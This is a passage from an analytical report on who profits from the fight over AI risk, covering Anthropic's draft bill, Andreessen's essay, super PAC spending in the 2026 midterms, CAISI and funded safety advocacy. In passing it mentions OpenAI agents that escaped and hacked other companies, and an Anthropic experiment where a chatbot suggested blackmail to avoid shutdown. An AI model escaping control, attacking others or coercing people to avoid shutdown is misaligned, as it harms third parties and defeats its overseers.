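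Anthropic also took direct action, and the text of its draft shows what it asked for, a record companies rarely leave. The text does not establish why Anthropic asked for it. The company could have written the clause on the courts because it feared political abuse or because it wanted to avoid being stopped. Since Congress has not adopted the draft, critics can show at most an attempt at corrosive capture, the weakening of an industry's own rules.

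This is almost the opposite of Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules its competitors cannot meet. Weak audits and a high bar for blocking models would also have helped OpenAI, Google and every other large developer. After Amodei's December remarks, some social media users again raised the fear that the rules might disadvantage open-weight developers, but that fear applies more to the duties in Anthropic's wider framework than to these clauses.

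Much of the remaining uncertainty is about what happened before the leak. Earlier versions of the draft would show whether Anthropic's lawyers added the extra limits on states or a congressional office asked for them. Emails between the policy team and Amodei would show what he had approved. The offices that received the text could say whether any of its wording went into a bill, which the public record does not yet show.

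## Who else gains from the fight over AI risk

When critics ask who profits from warnings about AI, they usually mean Anthropic or OpenAI. The dispute over those warnings has also brought money, votes or authority to other people, including some who think the warnings are nonsense. Financial filings and election results document some of these gains well. Others are plausible but much harder to trace to the warnings.

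### Investors against the "doomers"

A week after Sam Altman and others signed the statement on extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a long reply, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He called the fear of AI a moral panic that people were using to demand new laws. According to Shin (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he wrote the reply because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

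Andreessen applied Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive. He cites the Dodd-Frank law of 2010, which reformers wanted as a curb on the largest banks, and says those banks turned it to their advantage.

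Andreessen went further than Yandle and claimed that some Baptists are bootleggers too. He wrote that AI safety researchers and ethicists "are paid to be doomers", so readers should discount what they say. Alan Jacobs, a writer who published an annotated copy of the essay, replied that Andreessen also gets paid more as AI succeeds, since his firm invests in it, and that he never examines his own motives. Jacobs also followed a link Andreessen gave as evidence of people paid to attack AI. It led to Stanford researchers who had described many benefits of AI along with some risks.

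Someone who earns a salary by studying a danger has a reason to exaggerate it, and someone who invests in the technology has a reason to play it down. Neither motive determines how large the danger is. Andreessen partly accepted this, since he also argued about the danger itself, saying that AI cannot decide to kill anyone because it has no goals and is not alive. However, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked into other companies even though they were not alive.

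Andreessen has since put money behind his views. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Other donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and, as NOTUS (2026) reported, the AI search company Perplexity and the investor Joe Lonsdale. By April 2026 the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

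People who warn about AI have given these donors a convenient opponent. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs allied with the industry call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that favour Anthropic. David Sacks, who has started his own AI super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed doomers' rhetoric for the firebombing of Altman's home.

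The donations are well documented, but it is unclear how much the warnings helped attract them. State laws threaten the donors' investments regardless of who argued for them, so Andreessen and Brockman might have given as much if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

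### The warning about China

Andreessen's essay also contains a strong warning, that the "single greatest risk of AI" is China winning global dominance in it. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to use AI to control its own population and to spread the same methods abroad through telephone networks, loans and apps. He proposed letting American companies build AI as fast as they could, with no legal barriers to open-source models.

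Andreessen's warning is about who will control AI, while the extinction statement is about AI itself. But both predict a disaster that nobody can test in advance, and both create pressure to act before the evidence is in. Andreessen asked what would falsify the claim that AI could kill everyone, but he did not explain what would show that China had won, or how likely that was. Yandle's theory also fits Andreessen's warning. Some people sincerely fear authoritarian AI, and investors in American AI companies profit when legislators respond by leaving those companies alone.

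President Trump used the China argument in December 2025, when he signed an order meant to stop most state regulation of AI. "We have to be unified. China is unified," he said at the signing, according to an article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), a blog. Technology companies had argued that complying with different rules in each state would handicap them in a race with China. Like the FRONTIER Act sponsors' statements about public safety, Trump's remark is only indirect evidence of what persuaded him. Sacks already opposed state AI laws and was the order's main advocate in the White House, so fear of China may have been more a justification for the order than a cause of it.

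The China warning has run into the same limits as warnings of extinction. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws cited the warning in 2025, but the Senate removed the ban. Trump's order could not repeal any state's law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

People also use the China warning to argue for opposite policies. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen's partner argues that the Biden administration handed "cultural dominance" to Chinese open-weight models by favouring closed ones, so America should support open models. Amodei cites China when he asks for tighter chip controls, and Altman cited it in 2025 when he opposed requiring government approval for new models. Each drew the conclusion that suited his business, so a legislator who accepts the warning still has to decide which remedy, if any, would help.

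### Security agencies and rival states

No government department is obviously responsible for an AI that escapes everyone's control, but several already deal with hostile states. Security officials can gain authority when people see AI catastrophe as a threat to the state's survival. Scholars of international relations call presenting a problem this way "securitisation", and it makes exceptional measures easier to justify.

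The main American restrictions on AI chips came before the public warnings of 2023. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, citing their military uses. The pause letter appeared five months after the restrictions, so it cannot have caused them.

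Concerns about dangerous models and about China came together in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that extended chip licensing to much of the world. The rule also controlled which countries could get the most powerful closed models by requiring licences to export their weights. Its threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure that Biden's 2023 order had used for safety reporting.

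Commerce Department officials did not keep all of this authority. The Trump administration dropped the January rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Nvidia had given its own warning about China, that the controls would push Chinese customers towards Chinese chipmakers and help those chipmakers catch up.

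The US AI Safety Institute owes more to the warnings of 2023. The Biden administration announced it that November, days after the executive order on AI, and placed it in the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It began to turn towards security under Biden, forming a task force in November 2024 with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test models for national security risks.

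In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick complained that people had pursued censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he gave the centre a remit largely about national security. It was to test models for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden back doors in foreign models. It was also to oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier.

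In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, performed worse than American ones and were far easier for attackers to hijack. The findings may well be right, and they were also useful to an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

CAISI survived under a government that disliked the word "safety", and the draft SAFE AI Act would give it more power. Its new name and remit are on the public record, but the idea that its focus on rival states saved it is an inference. Officials may have kept it mainly for the voluntary testing agreements it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The change was also a loss for campaigners, because the remit no longer covers individual rights.

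### Campaign groups, donors and influencers

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors funded nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions that AI could end humanity. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and the people they supported found work at AI companies, universities, think tanks and federal agencies. Some AI safety groups have recently also begun paying online video makers to reach the general public.

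According to ControlAI's figures, the videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. The group also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a science programme founded by the YouTube star Hank Green, which received 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they made during that time was about AI's effects on society.

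Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, defends the campaigns by saying that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that many people now get their information from such creators. The creators don't all repeat their sponsors' views. Green said he wanted to give viewers a variety of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. Some of the sponsored videos leave out the worst forecasts and explain how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have misbehaved. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people of African descent, whom the usual AI safety channels might not reach.

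Critics object that the groups are paying to spread a claim that most experts reject. The Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for an imminent danger to humanity. The most alarming version of a story also gets more views in online video. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one that flopped about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the title alone would mislead viewers about the experiment's main subject.

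Video views are also weak evidence of influence, because someone can watch a video about extinction without changing their opinion or their vote. ControlAI has gained reach, but nobody has published a measure of how that reach affected support for the laws it wants. Funding is uneven too. At its planned rate, the Future of Life Institute's media programme would spend more in six months than PauseAI says it has spent since 2023.

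Some donors could gain financially as well. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, are among the main funders of AI safety work, and both invested early in Anthropic. Their shares would be worth more if strict rules helped Anthropic against its competitors. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. A ban would probably make his shares worth much less.

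A conflict of interest may show more clearly in what groups avoid asking for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises its safety practices, sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too close to AI companies to propose solutions that would hurt the companies, though he does not think advocates raise the alarm in order to help them. Researchers could test this by comparing the demands of groups that share donors with Anthropic to those of similar groups that do not.

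### Money in the 2026 midterms

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the congressional elections by 6 November. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards or campaigned against the AI industry in general spent $44.4 million. A tracker run by the writer Molly White put the total at $79 million. AI industry money went to both sides, since Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, the largest pro-safety spender.

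The two main networks spent against each other in June in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat.

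Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in remarks republished by Encode AI. Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, explained that Leading the Future had seemed frightening before the race and no longer did. Losing campaigners have an obvious reason to talk this way. But a super PAC gains power when legislators fear it, even in races it never enters, so it would lose influence if that fear faded. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

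| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Alex Bores; Public First for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint, a Republican; Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
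| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican; Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat; Public First for Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| California 11th district | Public First for Scott Wiener, a Democrat | Wiener won |
| Ohio, Senate | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against Jon Husted, a Republican | Husted lost to Sherrod Brown |
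| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts, a Republican | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Graham in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of its other general election money went to safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this tactic inflates a group's win rate. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that used it, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's three wins in the March primaries, all in safely Republican seats, are similarly weak evidence of influence.

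Public First's Democrats won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 53, while most of its Republicans lost. Two groups that attack the AI industry's political influence, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, reported the best record. All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost, including Husted, whom both groups opposed. Nearly all ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The same caution applies to Leading the Future's defeats.

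### Did AI decide votes?

*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. His figure seems to contradict NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

The results are compatible if the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who blames a nearby data centre for high electricity bills could name the cost of living as the main issue and still call data centres a major factor. The 1% figure therefore understates AI's part in the election, while the 56% figure probably overstates it, since people can call any number of things a major factor.

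Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions.

It is much less clear that the issue elected anyone to Congress. Christian Britschgi concluded in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) that voters had punished Trump and his party partly for supporting data centres. He also reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. He attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, so that the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to run such advertisements, which would make the advertisements look less effective than they were.

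Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known by the next day had records favouring rapid AI adoption. Interpreting this requires knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If nearly all did, the losers were typical of their party.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton gave AI a larger role, though a smaller one than prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Both could be right, because an issue can add to voters' anger at a party without being their main reason for rejecting it.

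Politicians also gained a campaign issue. Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and Brown called Husted "the face of data centers". Persily thought that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced voters' anxieties. If so, those executives helped to build support for candidates who wanted to restrain them. But the campaigns were mostly about electricity, jobs and control by large companies, and little in the results suggests that voters were reacting to warnings of extinction.

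Hashim expected Congress to pass a stronger frontier AI law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, because Democrats would have large majorities and members would be less afraid of the industry's money. Trump would still have to sign it. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left and said it was already looking towards 2028.

### What each side sought and got

| Actor | Outcome it sought | Position by December 2026 | Evidence for a gain |
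|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Brockman and Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | An order against state laws, but no act of Congress; defeats in competitive general elections | Strong for money raised, weak for lasting influence |
| Public First, backed by Anthropic | Binding safety rules and supporters in both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost; no federal law yet | Clear results, but a Democratic wave could explain them |
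| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making AI industry money a liability for candidates | All their general election targets lost | Same difficulty |
| Commerce Department export officials | Keeping advanced AI chips from China | Broad controls from 2022, partly relaxed in 2025 | Strong for their authority; the first controls came before the 2023 warnings |
| CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute | A continuing role in testing AI models | A new name, a security remit and a possible larger role in a draft bill | Strong for the remit, weak for why it survived |
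| ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute | Public alarm that leads to strict limits on the most powerful AI | Millions of video views, but no such limits | Strong for reach; effect on policy unmeasured |
| Opponents of data centres | Local bans and restrictions | Victory in 40 of 41 local contests | Strong |
| Candidates such as Brown, Andrews and Hinojosa | Election to office | All three won | Clear results, but analysts dispute AI's part in them |
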